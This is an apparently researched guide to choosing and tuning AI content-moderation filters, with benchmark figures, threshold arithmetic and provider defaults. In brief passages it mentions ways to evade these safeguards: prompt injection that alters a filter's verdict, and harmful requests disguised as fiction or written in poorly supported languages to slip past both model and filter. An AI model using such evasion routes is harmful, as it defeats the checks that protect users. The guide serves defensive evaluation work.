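A *blocklist* of banned phrases takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. Meta thinks it suits slurs, because they are typically offensive in any context. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a group that builds open-source safety tools, warns that simple rules can be poor at handling satire, coded language and fine distinctions. A list containing "kill" would block the toaster complaint and miss any threat that contains no listed word.

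A *trained classifier* learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It learns what the texts in each group have in common but never receives the policy itself. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's free moderation tool is of this type. Some classifiers are tiny by the standards of language models. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects attacks, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and the smaller one stops slightly fewer attacks.

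Classifiers can still react to alarming words much as a blocklist does. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions (35.7 per cent). One such question asked whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms was a crime. The model had no training for the task, so a properly trained one should do better, but such questions belong in any developer's test set.

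Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to act as a classifier. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set out to fix two problems with existing moderation tools. Each tool applied one fixed policy, and none distinguished between what a user asks and what a model answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and used the rest for testing. Every request to Llama Guard contains the task (check the user or check the agent), a numbered list of categories, the conversation and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

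To train the model to follow the list it receives, the researchers deleted the violated categories from the list in some examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A developer can therefore remove categories that don't apply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also invites developers to rewrite the category descriptions to suit their product.

Llama Guard 4 comes with the thirteen MLCommons categories, plus one for attempts to abuse a tool that runs code. Its "specialized advice" category includes replies that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe", so it might catch the chatbot telling a customer to keep using a sparking toaster.

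Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. A firm without one can pay to use a hosted copy. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 1,000 tokens per check, including the category list, 100,000 checks a day would cost $18. Meta recommends more complex systems where defamation, intellectual property or elections matter a great deal, because judging those may require up-to-date facts. The filter is itself a language model, so a prompt injection in the text it checks may change its verdict.

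### Filters that read the firm's own policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text to judge, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then gives its conclusion. Llama Guard also accepts edited categories, but Meta trained it on one particular set. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy it is given, so a developer can change a rule and enforce it the same day.

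The user guide recommends a policy in four parts:

- **Instruction:** what the model must do and the exact form of its answer.
- **Definitions:** short explanations of the key terms.
- **Criteria:** what violates the policy and what doesn't.
- **Examples:** four to six short cases close to the line, on both sides of it.

Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, perhaps a page of text, although the model can handle around 10,000. OpenAI and ROOST advise against using words such as "generally" and "usually" in the policy, and recommend stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. There should be a way to send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

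With a filter like this, the appliance firm can enforce its refund rule, which no published list of harms contains. Its policy might say that a reply violates the rule if it promises a refund on an item delivered more than thirty days ago, and is safe if it explains the terms or passes the request to staff. The policy could usefully include "I've asked a colleague to look into this" as a safe example and "Don't worry, you'll get your money back" as a violation if the item is too old. The model would need the delivery date to judge either reply, but ordinary code can compare two dates more reliably than any language model. The policy-reading filter is worth using to recognise vaguely worded promises, which code can't do.

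OpenAI's ready-made teen policies are prompts of this kind. A developer can also use them with other reasoning models, translate them, and add rules for a particular product. OpenAI suggests using them either to filter live content or to analyse stored material. Analysing stored material suits a small firm that can't accept the delay live filtering adds, but the firm then finds a problem only after the teenager has read the reply.

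Reasoning can slow a filter considerably. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a different reasoning filter, with 3 billion parameters, at about ten seconds per verdict, against 68 milliseconds for Na's own single-step filter. *COGNIT-Guard* gives 50 milliseconds as a typical limit for checking a prompt in a live service. When Na's test had the reasoning filter write out its reasoning again for the same items, only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text changed, which suggests that much of the reasoning had little effect on the verdict. Na tested only one reasoning filter and was promoting a rival design, so this finding may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard.

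OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that adding more policies to one prompt slightly lowers the model's accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The reasoning can help a developer find a badly worded rule, but it isn't reliable enough to quote to a customer as the reason for a block.

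Policy-reading filters are getting smaller. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced one with 3 billion parameters that handles text and images and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI saves a great deal of computing by using two filters for self-harm and biology. A small, fast classifier, tuned to miss very little, checks everything, and only what it flags goes to a slower reasoning model. The reasoning model can correct the classifier's false alarms but not its misses, which it never receives.

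### What a score means

Many filters return a *score* for each category, and the item counts as flagged if the score is above a *threshold*. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation gives the full result for one frame of a war film. The tool scored it 0.86 for violence, which it flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. The other eleven categories all scored below 0.003.

The score measures the tool's confidence that an item belongs in a category, not how severe the item is, so an image that scores 0.9 for violence may be milder than one that scores 0.6. An item can also belong in a category without breaking the firm's rules. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which would include the customer's photograph of a burned hand. A shop that blocked everything flagged as violent would block complaints from people its products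 had hurt, which are the complaints it most needs to read. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

A low score can mislead as well. Seven of OpenAI's thirteen categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. If a customer uploads a racist cartoon with no accompanying message, the tool returns zero for hate because it doesn't check images for that category.

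An output filter can flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful request. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that he wants to hurt himself, and it answers kindly and gives a helpline number. A filter set to block any mention of self-harm could replace that answer with an error message. By contrast, the original Llama Guard policy treated any reply to such a person, "even if entirely supportive", as inappropriate unless it linked to health resources. A firm that installs a ready-made filter adopts decisions like these, so it should read the category descriptions before it turns on blocking.

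*TWGuard* (2026) points out that filters built from language models often give only a verdict, with the threshold fixed in advance. To adjust the threshold, a developer has to extract a score. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that a developer can use the probability the model assigned to its first word as the probability of "unsafe". This works only if the probabilities vary. In the reasoning filter that Na studied, 99.8 per cent of the scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold had almost no useful effect. When Na limited that filter to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of acceptable items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

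### Showing the reply while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it, which is called *streaming*. This conflicts with output filtering because a filter can't check text the model hasn't written yet. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the whole reply is complete. If the firm streams the reply, it can delete a false promise of a refund only after the score arrives, when the customer may have already read it.

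The firm can hold each reply until the check is complete, or check each sentence as it appears. Na tested the second method with the fast filter, using a threshold chosen to catch harm early. The filter interrupted 95 per cent of harmful answers before they finished and held back 87.7 per cent of the harmful text. But it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless answers, which is too many for a shop to accept. A higher threshold would interrupt fewer harmless answers but let more harmful text appear before the filter stops a reply.

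Support replies are short, so the appliance firm should probably hold them and show a "typing" sign for another second. Waiting is a bigger problem for a product that writes long reports. That product could stream low-risk material and hold back anything on a sensitive subject, but it would then need to quickly check the user's request to tell which is which.

### The arithmetic of a rare problem

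The firm has to decide how strict to make its filter, whichever kind it picks. Suppose the chatbot now receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 (0.5 per cent) violate the policy and 99,500 are acceptable. The table compares two thresholds for the same filter. *Recall* is the share of violating messages that the filter catches, the *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable messages that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged messages that violate the policy.

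| | Stricter threshold | More lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Violations caught, out of 500 | 450 | 400 |
| Acceptable messages flagged, out of 99,500 | 1,990 | 199 |
| Precision | 18% | 67% |
| Staff time at 30 seconds per flagged message | About 20 hours a day | About 5 hours a day |

When acceptable messages outnumber violations by 199 to 1, a filter with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate is wrong in more than four in five of its flags, because the acceptable messages it flags far outnumber the violations it catches. Real filters tend to do worse on both measures. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), for example, Google's ShieldGemma 9B wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of acceptable items and missed half of the violations.

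Moving from the lenient threshold to the stricter one catches 50 more violations but also flags 1,791 more acceptable messages, about 36 for each additional violation caught. That is far too many if the violations are insults aimed at the chatbot, but it may be acceptable if they are messages in which customers describe plans to harm themselves and a flag only means that an employee reads the message.

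Precision figures from a test set can be very misleading for the same reason. If half of the test items were violations, the stricter setting would have a precision of 98 per cent, and the difference would come entirely from the mixture of messages. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend directly on how common violations are, so a developer who knows both can work out the precision to expect from the product's own traffic.

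### Adding the model's own refusals

The model is also a safeguard. If it refuses 95 per cent of the 500 violating messages, 25 get a harmful answer. An output filter that misses 10 per cent of those would let through 2.5 a day if its misses are independent of the model's. But the misses may well be related, because a request disguised as fiction, or written in a language that neither system handles well, could get past both. If the filter misses half of the harmful answers, 12.5 a day reach customers instead of 2.5.

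A filter that shares an origin with the model it checks may fail on the same messages. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout and training the result to classify, so a firm that runs the two together faces this risk. Meta also notes that the filter's training data may limit its judgement and how well it handles different languages. To test for shared failures, the firm should collect attacks that succeed against the model and measure the filter's recall on those alone, since recall on violations in general includes many that the model would have refused anyway.

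A good model also makes the output filter's flags less informative. Among 100,000 replies, only 25 are now harmful. At the stricter setting, the filter catches about 22 of them and wrongly flags about 2,000 other replies, so roughly one flag in 90 is correct. At the lenient setting, it catches about 20 and wrongly flags about 200, so roughly one flag in 11 is correct. If the developer blocks flagged replies automatically, the stricter setting would stop about two more harmful replies than the lenient one but block about 1,800 more acceptable ones.

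False alarms also add up across filters. If the firm put separate filters on the input and the output, and each wrongly flagged 2 per cent at random, at least one filter would flag about 3,940 of the 99,500 acceptable exchanges. Adding more layers, as is usually advised, reduces missed violations, but each layer that can block also adds false alarms. *TWGuard* reports from field use that false positives can substantially worsen the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

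### Choosing a threshold for each harm

The threshold for acting on a message should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the message violates the policy, *M* the harm done by missing a violation, and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the firm should act on any message with *p* above 0.01. The threshold is 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

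Nobody can measure *M* and *F* exactly, but even rough guesses show that one threshold for every category must be wrong somewhere. They also show that the threshold depends on what happens next. Sending a message to an employee does a customer less harm than blocking it, so *F* is smaller and the threshold for review can be lower than the threshold for blocking. The appliance firm might settle on something like this:

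- **Signs of self-harm:** a very low threshold. The chatbot shows a helpline message that staff have approved, and an employee reads the conversation.
- **Promises of money:** a low threshold. The reply waits for an employee, and code checks the date and amount.
- **Advice that a damaged appliance is safe:** a low threshold. A fixed warning to unplug it replaces the reply.
- **Swearing and insults from customers:** a high threshold, and only a log entry, unless the same account keeps doing it.

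OpenAI and ROOST's sample spam policy grades content in a similar way and reserves escalation for the top grade, which covers phishing, malware and fraud. Its rule for unclear cases is to lower the grade by one step and ask for clarification. That is sensible for spam, where a mistake does little harm, but the firm shouldn't copy the rule into a self-harm policy.

The formula works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 per cent of items scored 0.8 are violations. Developers can check this by labelling a sample from each range of scores. When Na's fast filter passed on the least certain half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent, so calibrated scores can help a firm decide what its staff should read. A shop could not review half of all its traffic, though, and would have to pass on a much smaller share.

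### Testing on the product's own traffic

A threshold that works on somebody else's data may fail on the firm's. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents whose threshold produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new kinds of task, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model (8 per cent) and 69 of 192 from the other (36 per cent). By the same rule of thumb as for the 200 awkward questions, a clean result on 192 replies is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.6 per cent, so the increase came from the change in tasks rather than from chance.

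Before launch, the appliance firm can run its filter on old customer emails, which contain many mentions of burned hands and many figurative threats. After launch, it can leave blocking off for the less serious categories while staff compare the flags with their own judgement. A random sample of 1,000 messages gives a rough false positive rate, with about 20 wrong flags at the stricter setting and two at the lenient one. The sample gives almost no information about recall, because it would contain only about five violations, and catching one more or fewer would change the result by 20 percentage points.

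To measure recall, the firm needs more violations than a random sample is likely to contain. It can label high-scoring messages and add attacks written by its staff, but if these are easy to catch, the measured recall will be too high. So staff should also read messages that the filter passed. At 90 per cent recall, about one in 2,000 of these should be a violation. If an employee reads 2,000 and finds six, the filter is probably missing far more than the firm believed.

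The firm needs to repeat its tests whenever the filter changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation tool and warns that policies based on the tool's scores may need recalibrating. The right threshold can differ widely between models. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models on a different task that also depends on a threshold, deciding when software should offer a user a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2 per cent varied more than threefold between them. The firm should keep its labelled messages, with the customers' details removed, and rerun the tests on them after every upgrade. It should also add new messages whenever it starts selling a different kind of product or serving customers in another language.

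## How well do the recommended filters perform?

Firms usually have to choose a filter before they have any traffic to test it on, so they start from other people's results. In the broadest independent comparison so far, the best filters caught more than nine in ten plainly harmful requests and almost never flagged a plainly harmless one. OpenAI's free moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard, the two filters developers come across first in the guides, caught 70 to 75 per cent of those harmful requests. Filters can perform much worse when the text is long, isn't in English, or covers a subject that makes harmless questions sound dangerous.

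### OpenAI's figures for its own tool

OpenAI reports one number per category, the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). Suppose an employee reads the test messages in order of the tool's score, most suspicious first. After each message, she can calculate the precision and recall the tool would have if it flagged only the messages she has read so far. The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. If the only violations are the first and third messages, precision is 1 when she reaches the first violation and two-thirds when she reaches the second. The area is roughly the average of these, 0.83. A tool that ranks every violation above every acceptable message scores 1.

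The measure covers every possible threshold, so a flattering choice of threshold can't inflate a tool's score. But this also means developers can't work out from the score how many violations the tool catches at the threshold OpenAI has set. The score also depends on how common violations are in the test set. A tool that rated messages at random would score about 0.5 if half of them were violations, but only about 0.005 on the appliance firm's traffic, where one message in 200 is a violation.

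OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives these figures for text:

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower categories within it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Involving minors: 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic: 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Stated intent: 0.826; instructions: 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening: 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening: 0.711 |
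| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 | Violent: 0.725 |

Every narrower category scores below the broad one. Threatening harassment may be harder to recognise than harassment in general, but it is presumably also rarer, and rarity alone lowers an AUPRC. OpenAI doesn't give the share of violations in each category, so readers can't tell how much each factor matters. The 0.673 for self-harm instructions is a reason to test that category carefully, but it doesn't prove that the tool handles it worse than the others. The document has no figures for images, although the tool checks them for six categories.

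The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI made the measurements when it released the model, on 26 September 2024, and says that they "do not cover more recent datasets or models". The model seems to be unchanged since then. In May 2026, its page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, listed a single dated version, from September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the model is based on GPT-4o. In late November 2026, OpenAI was still telling developers to call "omni-moderation-latest", in sample code that checks replies from GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless OpenAI has replaced the model without announcing a new version, a developer who calls the endpoint today gets a filter more than two years old.

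### The main independent comparison

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three sells a filter, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. They tested input filters on 1,400 requests, with 100 in each of eleven categories of harm and 300 harmless ones. Two of them approved every request, and they left out borderline cases. They tested output filters on 1,300 pairs of requests and answers, with the answers written by a model that has almost no safety training. They ran both tests five times. The table shows some of the best-known filters.

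| Filter | Recall, requests | False positive rate, requests | Recall, answers | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| Lakera Guard (commercial service) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.34 |
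| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 |

A filter's settings matter as much as the choice of filter. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which strict mode counts as harmful. If a developer counts it as harmless, recall on requests falls from 94.9 to 82.3 per cent, which would put Qwen3Guard, the leader, below gpt-oss-safeguard.

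The test provides much less evidence about false alarms. A false positive rate of 0.3 per cent here means that the filter flagged one of 300 harmless requests, and Waibl and colleagues put the true rate for Granite Guardian between 0.1 and 1.9 per cent. On the appliance firm's 99,500 acceptable messages a day, that would be about 100 to 1,900 wrong flags. The harmless requests were also unmistakably harmless, and none resembled a complaint from a customer who was burned by a toaster and writes that they could kill whoever packed it.

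A developer could skip the specialised filters and ask a general model whether a message is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which reports on an earlier version of the same benchmark, concluded that this approach beat every specialised system it tested. A year later, Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between the best general model and the best specialised filter, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. A general model's accuracy also depends on how the developer words the instruction. A longer instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5 to 84.5 per cent but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 93.9 to 86.1 per cent, so developers need to retest their instructions when they switch models.

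The researchers also found a flaw in their first attempt. A small Mistral model had scored highest, at about 97 per cent, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic test items. After the researchers had those items paraphrased, a check that few benchmark papers report, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent and no other system's score changed materially.

Determined users can evade filters, so all of these figures describe ordinary misuse better than they describe a persistent attacker.

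### Harmless questions that sound harmful

Medical questions are hard to filter because people with harmful and legitimate purposes ask about the same drugs. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones drawn from US medical licensing exams. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 98.6 per cent of the dangerous questions but also blocked 7.4 per cent of the harmless ones, including one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in palliative care. Granite Guardian 3.2 3B wrongly blocked 3.8 per cent and ShieldGemma 2B 5.3 per cent. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly blocked only 0.2 per cent, but it caught just 46.0 per cent of the dangerous questions.

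Li and colleagues also measured how filtering affects the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model that already refuses most such requests, gave unsafe answers 1.6 per cent of the time alone and 0.1 per cent with Llama Guard in front of it. But its score for safe, useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter put a bare refusal in place of answers that had declined the dangerous part and told people where to get help. For the appliance firm, this is the strongest argument against automatic blocking on health and self-harm. A parent who writes that a child has drunk kettle descaler needs the number of a poison helpline, and a good model would probably give it without the filter.

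Legal questions cause similar trouble, even for filters trained for the task, which the model in *COGNIT-Guard*'s test was not. In the legal part of *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2, the version the AI Alliance still describes, had an average false positive rate of 68.6 per cent. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 12.1 per cent and a 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 4.2 per cent. ShieldGemma and the original Llama Guard had no false positives, but neither would a filter that flagged nothing. Some categories contain few test items, so only the large differences are informative.

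The evidence on speech by and about minority groups is extensive but older. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, including OpenAI's, Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. They found that the services often rely on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, they wrongly flag people who argue against hatred or use a slur that their own group has reclaimed, and they miss hatred expressed in coded language. In one set of 400 examples about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

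OpenAI's tool was among the better ones, but its error rates varied widely with the material. It wrongly flagged 41.1 per cent of acceptable posts in a collection of short texts with explicit language. In a collection of social stereotypes and implied insults, it wrongly flagged only 9 per cent of acceptable posts but missed 53.4 per cent of hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors, and asked the companies for better guidance on setting them.

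They finished these tests in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its present model, so the rates may no longer hold. OpenAI still warns that the model may treat some groups differently. To reduce this, it trains on artificial sentences that apply the same insult either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket. With 69,000 such examples, an earlier version's AUPRC for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. This improvement doesn't show how often the present model flags a harmless sentence because it mentions Muslims or gay people.

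### Languages other than English

Outside English, the filters more often miss harmful requests than flag harmless ones. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had precision of about 95 per cent on two multilingual collections of requests, but recall of 58 per cent on one and 29 per cent on the other. ShieldGemma 9B had recall of 34 and 27 per cent. Almost everything these filters flag is harmful, so a developer who looked only at precision would think they worked well and overlook the many harmful requests they miss.

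Newer filters do better. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven filters on six existing multilingual benchmarks and reported *F1*, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.71, Qwen3Guard 8B 0.69, OpenAI's moderation tool 0.57 and Llama Guard 4 0.55. The researchers' own filter scored highest, at 0.82.

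*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one filter's makers report covering 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's report 119, but that the multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. Many of the tests are also translated, so a filter could do well on translated English threats and still miss an insult that exists only in Polish. OpenAI says its current model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but that doesn't show how its accuracy in any of them compares with English. If the appliance firm sells in Poland, it should have Polish speakers write some of its test messages, even if the filter's documentation lists Polish as supported.

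### Long conversations and agents

Most benchmarks use short texts, but a support conversation can reach a thousand words. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded harmful and harmless passages with neutral text from Wikipedia and tested whether 15 filter configurations still gave the right classification. The table shows recall for four of these configurations as the total length grew.

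| Filter | About 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Across all 15 filters, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. Length by itself explains only part of this drop. Recall fell by about 18 points when the researchers lengthened the texts with copies of the harmful passage, compared with 51 when they used harmless text. The main problem is dilution, in which the harmful passage has less effect on the filter's output as it becomes a smaller share of the text.

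A developer can reduce dilution by checking the text in pieces. The best configuration improved the average result of six filters by 22 per cent across five benchmarks. But splitting the text can remove the context that makes a piece harmful, as with a reply that says "Yes, that's perfectly safe". The appliance firm could check the latest question and answer together, and separately check the whole conversation. The exact rates may differ in practice because Wikipedia articles are not much like a customer's messages, but Llama Guard 4's loss of more than half its recall by 1,000 words is too large to ignore.

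Conversations can also turn harmful gradually, with no single message that stands out. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a score called AUROC to measure how well filters separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a filter ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The systems in the study scored about 1.0 on machine-written conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but the small version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

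Support chatbots often add documents to the conversation, such as pages from a product manual, and these can also change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia pages made filters more likely to judge content safe. This removed some false alarms but also caused filters to miss unsafe content. Even on safe questions, a third of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong. If a firm tests its filter only on bare questions, the results may not hold once manual pages are attached.

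Agents are harder to filter because a harmful action may contain no harmful words. A command to refund order 4471 to the wrong card reads like a correct one, and none of the usual categories covers it. OpenAI says its moderation tool checks what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description. It checks for the same thirteen categories there as it does elsewhere. Researchers have begun to test filters on the actions themselves. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests them on individual calls, and *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on longer sequences.

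Prompt injection is the risk in an agent's work that filters can more plausibly catch, and specialised tools catch it better than general models do. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, a detector called PIGuard caught 92.1 per cent of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, while no general model caught more than 69.2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because the researchers had asked them to look for harm, not injections. The tests also used single prompts rather than agents at work.

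### Why the same filter gets different marks

ShieldGemma 2B caught 18.3 per cent of harmful requests in one of these studies and a reported 98.5 per cent in the medical study, although the medical study's own count, 1,044 questions out of 1,100, works out at 94.9 per cent. Different questions alone are unlikely to explain such a gap. The testers' choices about the policy, the labels and how to run the filter can also affect the score.

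Policies on what counts as harmful differ most. Waibl and colleagues count as harmful a question about how to avoid being recognised at an orgy and one about stealing a colleague's ideas. OpenAI's category for sexual content covers material meant to arouse, so its tool could let the first question through and still follow its own policy. The most extreme case is the new test set in *BabelSafe*, which Zhao and colleagues built from 17 regulatory sources. OpenAI's tool caught about 1 per cent of the violations in it. Some of the rules concern how organisations develop and deploy AI, which OpenAI's categories were never meant to cover. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94 per cent of the simplest violations, but the researchers had given it the relevant rule with each item. They didn't do this for Llama Guard 4, which caught 30 per cent. Because only one of these two filters received the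 rules, the result is good evidence for giving a filter a written policy but can't reliably show which filter is better.

A filter's score also depends on how the test items were labelled. For *BabelSafe*, five language models voted on whether each item was a violation, and an item was kept only if at least four agreed. Zhao and colleagues then asked people to label a sample, and their labels matched the models' 81.6 per cent of the time on average. If nearly a fifth of the labels are open to dispute, a difference of two or three points between filters is very weak evidence that one is better.

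Even with the same labels, the tester's set-up can affect a filter's score. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares two published sets of results on the same multilingual answers. For four filters the F1 scores agree to within two points, but ShieldGemma 9B gets 31.8 in one set and 46.8 in the other. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write its own policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard, so any score for that model depends partly on the policy the tester writes.

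Published tests may also overstate the performance of filters that were trained on the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 published prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones. One Nvidia filter's accuracy fell from 64.8 to 24.1 per cent. According to the study, the published prompts may have leaked into training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, and either explanation would fit the results.

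The filters' rough ranking is more consistent across tests than their rates are. Llama Guard 4 caught less than gpt-oss-safeguard and strict Qwen3Guard in both *BELLS-O* and *LongGuard*, and it scored below both on the multilingual benchmarks. OpenAI's moderation tool had mediocre recall in every test that included it. Developers have good reason to shortlist gpt-oss-safeguard or Qwen3Guard ahead of the more familiar Llama Guard and OpenAI tools, although OpenAI's is free, takes much less work to set up, and is still far better than no filter.

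False positive rates carry over worst to new data. The clearest evidence is *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a company's report on its own filter. It gives a false positive rate for model answers of 4.3 per cent on the data used during development and 56.3 per cent on a held-out set. The appliance firm should test any filter on its own customers' complaints before letting it block replies, since even a filter's developers can be wrong about it by a factor of thirteen.

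## What does the provider filter itself, and what is left to the developer?

Before the appliance firm installs a filter, it should find out what its provider already filters. Some provider filters are off until a developer switches them on. Others are on by default, and the developer can adjust them. A third group runs on every request, and developers cannot turn it off. These compulsory filters concentrate on biology, chemistry and hacking, where providers fear that a single misuse could be catastrophic. Few customers will ask the firm's chatbot about those subjects, so the firm must itself handle most of what is likely to go wrong.

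### Filters the developer has to switch on

A developer can request scores from OpenAI's moderation tool in the same call that produces the chatbot's reply. OpenAI points out that the model "still generates normally", so a reply that scores 0.99 for violence reaches the customer unless the firm's own software checks the score and blocks the reply. The software also has to check for failed moderation, which returns an error in place of the scores. The tool doesn't classify audio, so for a telephone version of the chatbot, the firm would need to moderate a transcript.

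Anthropic offers free extra filters that screen prompts in real time, but developers have to email the company to get them. Anthropic says only that the filters are meant to detect potentially harmful prompts, so developers should ask which harms they cover before relying on them.

Google's filters are the most likely to surprise developers. *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for its cloud customers, lists four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, all four are off unless the developer sets a threshold. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the separate Gemini API, gives the same default and attributes it to "the model's inherent safety". A firm that relied on an older model's default filters could therefore have lost them just by switching to a newer model.

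The cloud documentation also contradicts itself, because its instructions for direct web requests still label the medium threshold as the default. It is safest to set all four explicitly and in one place. Google scores each reply for the probability and the severity of harm. Settings made through the API use both scores unless the developer chooses otherwise, while settings made in Google's web console use only probability, so the same threshold can block different replies.

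Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service named Bedrock and also leaves extra filtering to the customer. AWS says the models have their own safety mechanisms and that customers can add further checks on inputs.

### Filters that run until someone changes them

Of these three cloud companies, only Microsoft turns on a broad set of adjustable filters by default. Microsoft checks both prompts and replies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and acts on anything it rates as medium severity or above. It also checks prompts for *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and checks replies for protected text and code. For models that read images, it also checks for requests to identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

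A filter that rates severity may suit the toaster complaint better than OpenAI's scores, which measure confidence. "I could kill whoever packed it" is clearly violent language, so a confidence score might well flag it, but it is mild, so a severity filter might let it through. The firm would still have to test this.

Any Azure customer can set the thresholds to low, medium or high, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires approval. Microsoft accepts applications for full control only from "managed customers" and says that nobody can currently become one. This restriction shouldn't be a problem for the appliance firm, but it might be for a publisher of crime novels or a charity that helps victims of violence.

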